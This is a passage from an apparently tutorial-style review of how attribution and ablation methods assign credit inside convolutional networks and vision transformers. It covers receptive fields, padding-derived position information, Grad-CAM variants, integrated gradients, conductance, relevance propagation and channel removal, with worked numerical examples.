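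Luo and colleagues derived this for linear networks with equal or random weights, and simulations with ReLUs gave nearly the same result. Shrinking the grid between layers enlarges the effective field, while shortcut connections make it smaller. Training also changes it. In a ResNet that labelled every part of a street scene, units in the top layer had a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards, or roughly 7% of the theoretical area. These figures come from one trained network, and the gradient measures typical influence rather than what mattered in a particular photograph.

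When ResNet-50's 7-by-7 map is enlarged to fit a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The theoretical receptive field of a cell is more than 400 pixels wide, so almost any cell could depend on almost any pixel. If its effective receptive field is anything like the one Luo and colleagues measured, a cell responds to an area several times as wide as its square. A cell over the grass beside a Labrador's head may therefore be bright because of the ear. Enlarging the map also smooths the transitions between cells, which creates curved outlines that seem to follow the animal but contain no more detail than the original 49 numbers.

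BagNets are easier to interpret in this respect, because each of their cells depends on a patch of known size and nothing else.

*¶ILCRO* (Moens, Yu and Salimi-Khorshidi, 2020) applied the path-counting argument to the whole image. Pixels near the centre have more paths to the output than pixels near the edge, so untrained networks are usually most sensitive to the centre and only later learn to use the periphery. Some of the brightness in the middle of a heat map could therefore come from the architecture. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) points out that papers on detecting AI-generated images typically show only a few maps, too few for readers to tell an informative map from a fixed spatial preference. A simple check is to average the maps of many unrelated photographs. If the average looks much like the map in question, that map reveals little about its own photograph.

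A dark background can also mislead, because positive and negative credit may have cancelled there. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) traced single deep channels back to the pixels in four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50. The image recovered from one channel usually contained much of the scene. Shu then made one combined image from the channels with positive weights for the predicted class and another from those with negative weights. Both included the background, but it largely cancelled when they were added, leaving an image concentrated on the object. Each channel's image is traced back from every position where the channel is active, so it does not measure how far a single cell's influence extends.

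### How position gets into the channels

A filter has the same weights everywhere, so its response to a pattern should not depend on where the pattern is. Near the edges of the image, however, it does. Most convolutional layers surround their input with a border of zeros, called zero padding, so that the grid does not shrink. Consider a blank one-dimensional image with the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a filter that adds three neighbouring values. With a zero at each end, the first layer outputs 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. A second such layer outputs 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. The activations vary with the distance from the edge even though the image is uniform, and each further layer spreads this difference further inwards.

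Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether trained classifiers contain position information. They froze the weights of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 and trained a small readout on the networks' activations to produce the same ramp, rising from left to right, for every photograph. The readout was a single three-by-three filter without padding, so it could not obtain position from its own borders.

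| Input to the readout | Correlation with horizontal position |
|---|---|
| Pixels of the photograph | 0.01 |
| VGG-16 with its padding removed | 0.38 |
| VGG-16 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 |

On plain white images, the correlations were higher still, at 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152, so the readout did not need image content. When the readout used one block of VGG-16 at a time, the correlation rose from 0.10 for the first block to 0.66 for the last, as expected if the information spreads inwards from the borders.

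Removing the padding from a network that was trained with it may also damage other features, so the drop from 0.74 to 0.38 does not by itself show that padding supplies the position information. But when Islam and colleagues added a border of zeros to the pixel readout, its correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.27, and to 0.40 with a border twice as wide. A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), again identified zero padding as the source of position information and found that this information helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

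Global average pooling does not necessarily remove information about position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) placed images in different cells of a larger grid and trained networks to identify the cell from the pooled output. The networks could do this because the channel means still carried the position. Shuffling the order of the channels interfered with the location task much more than with object recognition.

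A bright cell may therefore reflect both what is in the picture and where it is. Suppose a channel responds to smooth blue areas, and more strongly near the top edge. In a photograph of the sky, part of its contribution comes from being near the top, but the heat map shows only the total. Cropping the photograph slightly can reveal the effect of position, because the remaining content stays the same while its distance from the edges changes. Islam, Jia and Bruce give examples from a network that predicts which parts of a picture stand out. It selected different regions after a small crop.

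Some networks also seem to learn to preserve information about vertical position. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) reduced each filter's weights to three main components and displayed them as colours. Filters in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 showed horizontal stripes, meaning their weights differ between rows but vary little within a row. The output of such a filter depends on whether one thing lies above or below another, but depends little on whether it lies to the left or right.

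AlexNet has no such stripes. Its first fully connected layer connects directly to the grid, so it can give each position its own weights, and those weights vary strongly with height in the image. Petrov and colleagues hypothesise that networks learn the stripes to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise remove. The absence of stripes in AlexNet fits this hypothesis, although AlexNet differs from the other networks in many other ways.

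Weight banding makes the vertical placement of credit less certain. On a 7-by-7 grid, a three-by-three filter covers three rows, or 96 of the photograph's 224 pixels in height. If a striped filter responds to fur above grass, the heat map places the credit in the middle row, even though some of the evidence came from the rows above and below.

### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

In vision transformers, the location of an activation can be a worse guide to its cause. These networks divide the photograph into patches and keep an activation vector for each. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates these vectors. If $h_i$ is the vector of patch $i$, a simplified version of the update is

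$$h_i' = h_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,V h_j$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and the sum runs over all patches. The weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the content of the patches. A convolutional filter can reach only its neighbours, so information from a distant object needs many layers to arrive, and its influence fades with distance. Self-attention can copy it across the whole picture in one layer. The term $h_i$ passes the patch's own content along, so many features do stay near their source.

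*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) compares where features fire with what causes them to fire. It uses sparse autoencoders trained on the layers of a large vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Researchers usually interpret an autoencoder feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. The paper's method, CaFE, instead attributes the feature's activation to patches of the original image.

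One feature was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the attribution highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Han and colleagues found that the feature fired only when spilled pills appeared with a frowning face, and they called it "Despair". Someone who looked only at the most active patch would have described the feature as a floor detector.

They checked the attributions with an insertion test. Starting from a blank image, they added patches in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. In the layers they tested, the activation recovered faster when patches were ordered by attribution than when they were ordered by their own activations. This was also true, by a small margin, for features that fired in the right place.

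Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match their causes. Such features were rare before layer 9, and the few they found there belonged to the class token, an extra vector that summarises the image and has no location. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Activation maps are therefore often right, but you cannot tell from the map alone when it is wrong. The judgements were subjective, and the figures come from a single model.

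The term "Grad-CAM" is also less definite for transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published work, found several methods with this name that apply gradients directly to the attention weights $a_{ij}$, without averaging the gradients into channel weights as Selvaraju and colleagues did. Other papers did not specify which internal values they used. Two maps labeled "Grad-CAM" may therefore measure different things.

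### Randomising the network

A heat map that highlights the dog in an image looks convincing whether or not it reflects how the network works. The best-known early test of whether it does comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively layer by layer or in a single layer with the others left intact, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network has learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which should change the maps for the same reason.

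"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomises a network's weights and compares the maps from before and after. It measures their similarity in several ways, including the rank correlation of the pixel values. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU in the backward pass, still produced convincing pictures after randomisation. So did gradient times input, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the test because randomising the weights changed their maps.

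Later work showed that the test's result depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with networks trained to identify one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its map looked clearly different from that of a random network. It passed this version of the test, as did plain gradients. When an image contains only one prominent object, a random network and a trained one may both highlight it, so similar maps do not prove that the method ignores the weights.

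Researchers still use the randomisation test. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a classifier for crop diseases whose Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform after the final stage and the classifier were randomised. This shows that the maps did not merely trace the outline of the leaf. The test is a weak requirement for Grad-CAM, though, because its maps are built from gradients that pass through the randomised layers. A method can also depend on the trained weights and still assign credit to the wrong positions.

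### A network that cannot use part of the picture

Testing whether credit falls in the right place requires knowing which parts of the image a network uses. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) built a network that could not use one region. They took a design based on VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. After training on ImageNet, the network still had the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

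The top five rows of the grid correspond to the top 80 rows of pixels in an enlarged heat map, but their theoretical receptive fields extend down to row 170. The 90 rows of pixels in between can therefore affect the output, even though they lie beneath disconnected cells. Only the lowest 54 rows, 24% of the image, have no effect. A cell thus corresponds only loosely to the square beneath it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of test images, one by combining ImageNet photographs and the other with an image generator. Each image has one object in the upper part and another of the same class in the lowest part. They scored each map by taking the Euclidean norm of its values in the unusable region as a percentage of the norm of the whole map. A correct map would score 0, and a uniform map would score 49.

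| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients differently from Grad-CAM, and Eigen-CAM draws the main pattern in the activations without using the class. Every method that applied one weight to a whole channel gave credit to the second object, which could not have affected the answer. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which don't use gradients, did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, so the error comes from the shared weight rather than the use of gradients.

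Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a related result for a simpler network with random weights, in which they disconnected half of the grid. With more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the disconnected half. Their lower bound on this value grows with the pixel values in the patch, so Grad-CAM highlights places with strong input whether or not the later layers use them.

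Unlike comparisons with object outlines, this test has a known right answer, but it catches only one kind of error. HiResCAM scores zero because the gradient is zero wherever the weights are zero, just as activation times gradient gave no credit to the disconnected photographs in the test by Rao and colleagues. The score does not show that HiResCAM divides credit correctly within the usable part of the image, and it is not exact there because the network has further fully connected layers. The result also has little bearing on the last layer of ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree.

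*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses synthetic images with known relevant pixels to check the measures researchers use when the relevant pixels are unknown. Most of these measures mask part of a photograph and record how the prediction changes. As with ablating a channel, the result depends on the replacement values.

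## Attribution along a path from a baseline

Activation times gradient uses the gradient at a single point, the photograph itself. Path methods start from a reference input, such as a black image, change it gradually into the photograph, and add up each unit's effect on the output along the way. Adding up the effects corrects two kinds of error that a single gradient can make.

### Two errors of a single gradient

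Suppose that a network doubles its input and then caps the result at 1:

$$y=2x,\qquad z=\min(y,1)$$

At $x=1$, the hidden unit $y$ is 2 and the output $z$ is 1. Raising $y$ slightly does not change $z$, so the gradient is zero and activation times gradient gives $y$ a score of $2\times 0=0$. But the input affects the output only through $y$, so $y$ accounts for all of $z$. This failure is called saturation, where the output depends on a unit but no longer responds to small changes in it. The example comes from Dhamdhere and colleagues, whose paper misprints the minimum as a maximum.

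Activation times gradient can also make the opposite error, the overshoot already seen just above a threshold. With $y=x$, $z=\max(y-1,0)$ and $x=1.1$, it gives $y$ a score of 1.1 for an output of 0.1, because it applies the local gradient of 1 to the whole range from zero to 1.1.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. If $F$ is the output to be explained, such as a logit, the integrated gradient of pixel value $p$ is

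$$\text{IG}_p=(x_p-x'_p)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_p}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, the images along the line are darkened copies of the photograph, and $\alpha$ is their brightness. In the threshold example, the gradient is 1 only over the last eleventh of the line, so the score is $1.1\times\tfrac{1}{11}=0.1$, which matches the output.

The scores always add up correctly. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

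$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha}=\sum_p (x_p-x'_p)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_p}$$

and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x)-F(x')=\sum_p\text{IG}_p$. This property is completeness. In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advised users to check it.

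### Conductance

Integrated gradients assign credit to pixels. To assign it to a hidden unit $h$, Dhamdhere and colleagues counted only the part of each pixel's gradient that passes through that unit. They called the result conductance:

$$\text{Cond}_h=\sum_p (x_p-x'_p)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_p}\,d\alpha$$

The proof of completeness takes one more step. If every route from the pixels to the output passes through a layer, the chain rule gives

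$$\sum_{h}\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_p}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_p}$$

where the sum runs over all units in the layer. Adding up the conductances therefore restores the integrated gradients of the pixels, whose total is $F(x)-F(x')$. The condition about routes matters in the networks discussed here. The whole output of an InceptionV1 module satisfies it, but one of its branches does not, and in ResNet-50 the layer must include what the shortcut connection carries.

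A channel's conductance is the sum over its units:

$$\text{Cond}_c=\sum_{i,j}\text{Cond}_{c,i,j}$$

Summing over channels instead gives the conductance of a position, and summing over any other group of units in the layer gives the conductance of that group. Positive and negative terms can still cancel within a sum, as they do with activation times gradient.

The original formula was awkward to compute because it needs the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to write extra operations for their software and limited one of their tests to 100 images as a result. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the difficulty by moving the sum over pixels inside the integral. The sum of $(x_p-x'_p)\,\partial h/\partial x_p$ is simply the rate at which the unit's activation changes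 along the line, so

$$\text{Cond}_h=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\Big|_{k}\,\big(h_k-h_{k-1}\big)$$

where $h_k$ is the unit's activation at step $k$. At each step, one multiplies the change in activation by the current gradient. In the saturation example, five steps take $y$ through 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two values and 0 afterwards, so the estimate is $0.4+0.4=0.8$. With 25 steps it is 0.96, and the exact value is 1.

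In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the gradient is the same at every step, so a unit's conductance is the change in its activation from the baseline, multiplied by its class weight and divided by the number of spatial positions. This equals activation times gradient only if the unit is inactive on the baseline image. Biases can make a hidden unit active even when every pixel is black.

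Integration does not always improve predictions of what happens when units are removed. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of units whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, then compared the change in output with the units' total score. Conductance had almost the same average error as a single gradient multiplied by the difference in activation. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from the baseline back through the network by fixed rules, had a 43% lower error in the second convolutional layer. They cautioned against generalising from the similar errors of conductance and the single gradient, because a single gradient is still vulnerable to saturation.

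### Internal influence

A related measure leaves out the change in activation altogether. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, defined a unit's internal influence as its average gradient over a chosen set of inputs, which may be a single photograph, all images of a class, or the line from a baseline. For the line, it is

$$\text{Inf}_h=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,d\alpha$$

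Compared with conductance, the factor $dh/d\alpha$ is missing. Dhamdhere and colleagues showed that this can reverse the sign. If $y=-x$, $z=y$ and $x=1$, the output falls from 0 to −1, but the influence of $y$ is +1. The table gives the scores of $y$ in all three examples, with a baseline of zero:

| | $y=2x$, $z=\min(y,1)$, $x=1$ | $y=x$, $z=\max(y-1,0)$, $x=1.1$ | $y=-x$, $z=y$, $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
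| Change in output | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |

The error also appears in trained networks. In the InceptionV1 test, the effects of removing single channels had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.49 with internal influence. In a network that judges whether film reviews are positive, the correlations were 0.88 and −0.43. Dhamdhere and colleagues traced the negative correlation to the missing factors, one of which was mostly negative in that network.

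Leino and colleagues replied that influence and attribution measure different things. Influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, and they saw no reason why sensitivities should add up to the output. On this reading, the +1 is correct because raising $y$ would raise $z$. They also noted that some established measures of voting power in game theory do not satisfy completeness.

Influence can help identify the units that matter to a class. Leino and colleagues ranked the units of a fully connected layer in VGG-16 by influence and kept only those with the strongest positive and negative values for one class. With less than a quarter of the units, the reduced network recognised 71% of chainsaws, compared with 14% for the full network, and mistook nothing else for a chainsaw. When they measured influence on the difference between the scores for "sports car" and "convertible", the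 most influential channel in a middle layer responded to the car's hard top. But influence does not measure what share of a particular logit came from the hard top, which is what a contribution is meant to measure.

### How few channels a prediction needs

Dhamdhere and colleagues computed the conductance of all 5,484 channels in the nine modules of InceptionV1. They reported that 5 to 10 channels typically account for the classification of a photograph. To check this on 100 photographs, they removed channels in order of conductance until the predicted class changed, which took 3.7 removals on average and at most 16. Only three photographs required more than ten. Removing the ten channels with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five of the 100 photographs.

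These numbers show that conductance finds channels the prediction depends on, but the other 5,470 or so may also contribute. The predicted class changes as soon as another class scores higher, which may take only a small drop in its score if the two were close. The count also spans nine modules, so a channel in an early module and one that it feeds in a later module may carry the same evidence.

Some channels had high conductance for photographs of several classes, such as one in mixed3a that responded to glare and one in mixed4c that responded to red areas. A channel characteristic of meerkats also had high conductance for a photograph of a titi monkey, and one characteristic of cheeseburgers responded to a bagel.

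In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) repeated the removal test on ResNet-152, using conductance averaged over many images. In an early convolutional layer, removing the units with the highest conductance first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing those with the lowest first preserved it better than removing units at random. In the second-to-last layer, which is fully connected, the order made little difference. Lundstrom and colleagues suggest that importance is spread evenly there because the layer serves 1,000 classes.

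They also restricted the sum over pixels to one part of the image to find the units that carry the evidence from that part. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked the units of a convolutional layer by their conductance from the right-hand light and removed the top 1%. The network's confidence stayed above 99%, but the integrated gradients moved from the right-hand light to the left-hand one. When they instead ranked the units by conductance from the whole image, removing the top 1% lowered the confidence from 98% to 94% and scattered the attributions. This is one selected image, but it shows that a prediction may not need the units with the highest conductance from one object if a second object can supply the same evidence.

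Melander and colleagues applied integrated gradients with ten steps to the hidden layers of ResNet-50. In deeper layers, fewer channels accounted for most of the contribution to a prediction. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contributed together across images. In one test, they removed 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two groups most associated with the class "black widow". This greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. The result is stronger evidence than a changed label because the damage was specific.

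### Relevance propagation by channel

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, assigns credit without a path. It starts with the logit and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and that unit $i$ in the layer below feeds it $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$, its activation multiplied by the connecting weight. The basic rule is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

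If three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6, 4 and −2. These still total 8, so every layer's relevance adds up to the logit. The rule becomes unstable when the inputs nearly cancel. Inputs of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so with the same relevance they would receive 240 and −232. Variants of the rule add a small constant to the denominator or give positive inputs extra weight.

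In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the same result as activation times gradient, an equivalence that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include in their survey. An active unit's activation equals the sum of its inputs. If its relevance is its activation times its gradient $g_j$, the sum cancels with the denominator, and the unit below receives

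$$R_i=a_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,g_j=a_i\,g_i$$

where $j$ runs over the active units. The results differ in networks with biases, because the rule above shares the bias's effect among the inputs, and they differ again when an analyst uses one of the variants.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. For example, these two always have the same output:

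$$\max\big(0,\;\max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\big)\qquad \max\big(0,\;\max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$

For $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, the output is 1. The basic rule assigns attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs in the left-hand network but 2 and −1 in the right-hand one. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The basic rule's inconsistency is a serious objection to it if the aim is to explain a function of the pixels. The objection has less force for channels, which are part of how a particular network computes its function.

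An ordinary LRP heat map combines the evidence from all channels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) separated this evidence by channel in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), runs LRP from the logit down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero, and continues down to the pixels. The resulting heat map shows that channel's contribution to one prediction. Its values add up to the channel's relevance, and the maps for all channels in the layer add up to the ordinary heat map. Conductance can produce a similar map without its sum over pixels.

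For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the bird's head. The channel maps separated the red patch and black eye on the head from the dots on the body, and a channel for dots had the highest relevance. In another example, four channels of a VGG-16 network responded to buttons. For a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. A map of positions alone could not have shown this because all four channels were active in much the same places.

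Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether such maps help people. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. They then asked online workers, 25 for each method, whether the border affected a prediction.

| Explanation shown | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP maps with example images | 89% | 73% |
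| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

Participants who saw integrated gradients scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, yet reported the highest confidence. The comparison favours CRP because only its participants saw example images for each channel, which Achtibat and colleagues chose by relevance. It therefore supports combining maps with examples, but it cannot show that relevance propagation divides credit more accurately than a path method.

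### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients explain the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, so the explanation depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, the factor $x_p-x'_p$ is zero for every black pixel, and the plumage of a blackbird receives no attribution even if the network recognises the bird by its colour. Conductance avoids part of this problem, because a hidden unit that detects a dark shape on a bright background can change its activation as the background brightens. But a unit whose activation stays the same all along the line has a conductance of zero, however much the logit depends on it.

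Sundararajan and colleagues answer that some baseline is unavoidable, because calling something a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score is not enough because an imperceptible alteration can give a photograph of a microscope a score of zero for "elephant", and an explanation that used this photograph as the baseline would partly reflect the alteration. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions. They preferred black because it made edges clearer, which helps presentation but does not show that black is the right comparison.

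Others average over several baselines, such as a black and a white image or a sample of training photographs. Completeness then holds for the average, so the scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the mean output over the baselines. Averaging removes the special treatment of black pixels, but the credit depends on which photographs are in the sample. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) still describes dependence on the baseline as one of the main practical limitations of integrated gradients, and proposes sampling baselines along the path itself.

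### The choice of path

Once the baseline is fixed, every path to the photograph gives the same total but can divide it differently among the features. In the earlier example of an ear and fur that affect the output only together, the output was $\max(0,e+f-4)$ with $e=f=3$. If both activations rise together from zero, they pass the threshold two-thirds of the way along, and each receives an attribution of $3\times\tfrac13=1$. Their total of 2 matches the output, whereas activation times gradient gave them 3 each.

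Conductance may not produce this even split. The pixels change along a straight line, but the activations may not. If the ear detector reaches 3 while the picture is still dark, and the fur detector starts to respond only then, only the fur detector's activation is changing when the output begins to rise, so the fur receives 2 and the ear receives nothing. Conductance may therefore give more of the credit for a joint effect to features the network can detect only in bright images than to features it can detect in dark ones.

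The case for a straight line rests on symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the baseline and the photograph, they should receive equal credit. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function, but Lerma and Lucas later found others, which Lundstrom and colleagues describe as less simple. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averaging over many paths can also guarantee symmetry. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, the straight line gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller input all along the line. Raising the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these results "somewhat subjective", but noted that the number of possible orders makes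 the second method impractical for images.

They also claimed that path methods are the only ones to satisfy completeness and three other basic requirements. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this is false as stated. The claim relied on a theorem about dividing a project's cost among its users, which assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues restored the result for paths on which no input reverses direction by adding a requirement. If moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output, no input should receive negative credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives further sets of requirements meant to single out the straight line.

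Even the repaired theorem does not justify conductance, because a hidden unit's activation can rise and then fall as the picture brightens. Suppose the output is the product of two hidden units, $h$ and $g$. First $h$ rises from 0 to 2 while $g$ is 0, then $g$ rises to 1, and finally $h$ falls to 1. The final output is 1, and the conductances are 2 for $g$ and −1 for $h$. So $h$ receives negative credit although its activation ends higher than at the baseline and raising it never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that hidden activations can reverse, and took this as a sign that such paths can be useful. Dhamdhere and colleagues called conductance "mathematically natural" but never claimed it was the only valid definition.

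Leino and colleagues raise a different concern, that darkened photographs may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's gradients on them may be a poor guide to how it treats real images. Several newer methods change the path. A straight path makes all features appear at the same rate, so *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces the dominant structure of the image first and the detail later. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that such variants keep the basic properties of integrated gradients, except possibly symmetry. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) addresses how to divide the change in output at each step. If two features have gradients of 1 and 3, dividing the change in proportion to the gradients gives them 25% and 75%, while dividing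 it in proportion to their squares, as another existing method does, gives 10% and 90%.

Analysts also differ in which path they use for hidden layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but notes that recent benchmarks for language models use subtly different versions. One alternative is to draw a straight line directly between the two sets of hidden activations. In the ear-and-fur example, this always gives an even split if both activations start at zero, but the activations along the line may be ones that no image would produce. Two results labelled "integrated gradients" for the same channel, photograph and baseline can therefore differ if they use different paths.

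## What removing channels and positions shows

Attribution methods estimate how much an output depends on a channel or position, while ablation measures this by removing it and observing how the output changes. But removal alters the network, so how far the result applies to the intact network depends on the removal method and on what else in the layer carries the same information.

### Four ways to remove something

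Training fits a network's later weights to the activations that real photographs produce. Every method of removal can feed those weights something else.

Zero ablation sets a channel's whole map to zero. Suppose a channel takes values between 4 and 6 in every photograph. Setting it to zero removes the differences between photographs, but it also lowers the input to later detectors by about 5, which may switch some of them off everywhere. Mean ablation sets the channel to its average, here 5, which removes only the differences.

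Replacing a channel with its mean has the opposite weakness when the channel is usually at 0. If a floppy-ear channel is at 0 in nine photographs out of ten and at 10 in the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Mean ablation would add a weak floppy-ear signal to every photograph without a floppy ear. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two methods in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. As they removed more channels, setting them to zero harmed performance significantly less than setting them to their means. Channels that are usually at 0 may be the reason, though the experiment did not test this.

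One can remove a position by setting its activation vector to zero or by altering the photograph. Blurring a region removes its detail without adding a hard-edged grey box, but it still creates a border between a sharp area and a smooth one, which InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to. Blurring also affects more than one cell of the grid, because the receptive fields of neighbouring cells overlap.

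The fourth method searches for the removal. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, gave each channel of a layer a number $m_c$ between 0 and 1 and multiplied the channel's whole map by it. An optimiser then looked for the mask that gives the highest class score:

$$m^*=\arg\max_m\; y_k(m\odot A)-\lambda\,P_a(m)$$

Here $m\odot A$ is the masked activation tensor, and the penalty $P_a$ pushes a chosen share $a$ of the mask's entries to 1 and the rest to 0. Repeating the search for several values of $a$ gives the smallest set of channels that keeps the score above a threshold. The search tests channels as a group instead of removing them one at a time.

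A learned mask can also raise the class score by altering the network's state. In the earlier example of a layer with an edge channel and two identical ear channels of opposite weight, the logit was 0.2. A mask allowed to keep two of the three channels would drop the negative ear channel and raise the logit to 1.7. The selected channels support the class, but the network never reaches that score on the real photograph with all channels present.

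### When one channel can stand in for another

Suppose a later detector computes $y=\max(a,b)$ from two channels, both with the value 1. Removing either channel leaves the output unchanged because the other is still 1, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Testing the channels only one at a time would therefore miss that the output depends on them.

The opposite happens with $y=\min(a,b)$, where both channels must be present:

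| | $y=\max(a,b)$ | $y=\min(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both channels | 1 | 1 |
| Output without $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Output without $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| Output without either | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each channel | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among its members. A channel's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the output when it is added, taken over all orders of adding the channels one at a time. When the output is the maximum of the two channels, the first one added raises it by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each channel averages one half. When the output is the minimum, only the second one added raises it, so each channel again averages one half.

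Shapley values always add up to the full change in output, while the effects of removing each channel separately may not. But the Shapley values are the same in both columns, even though keeping the output at 1 requires only one channel for the maximum and both for the minimum. A learned mask would show this difference, but for the maximum, which channel it kept would be arbitrary.

Trained networks have many channels that could compensate if another were removed, such as InceptionV1's several floppy-ear detectors or channels that detect the same feature at slightly different orientations.

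### Neuron Shapley and its cost

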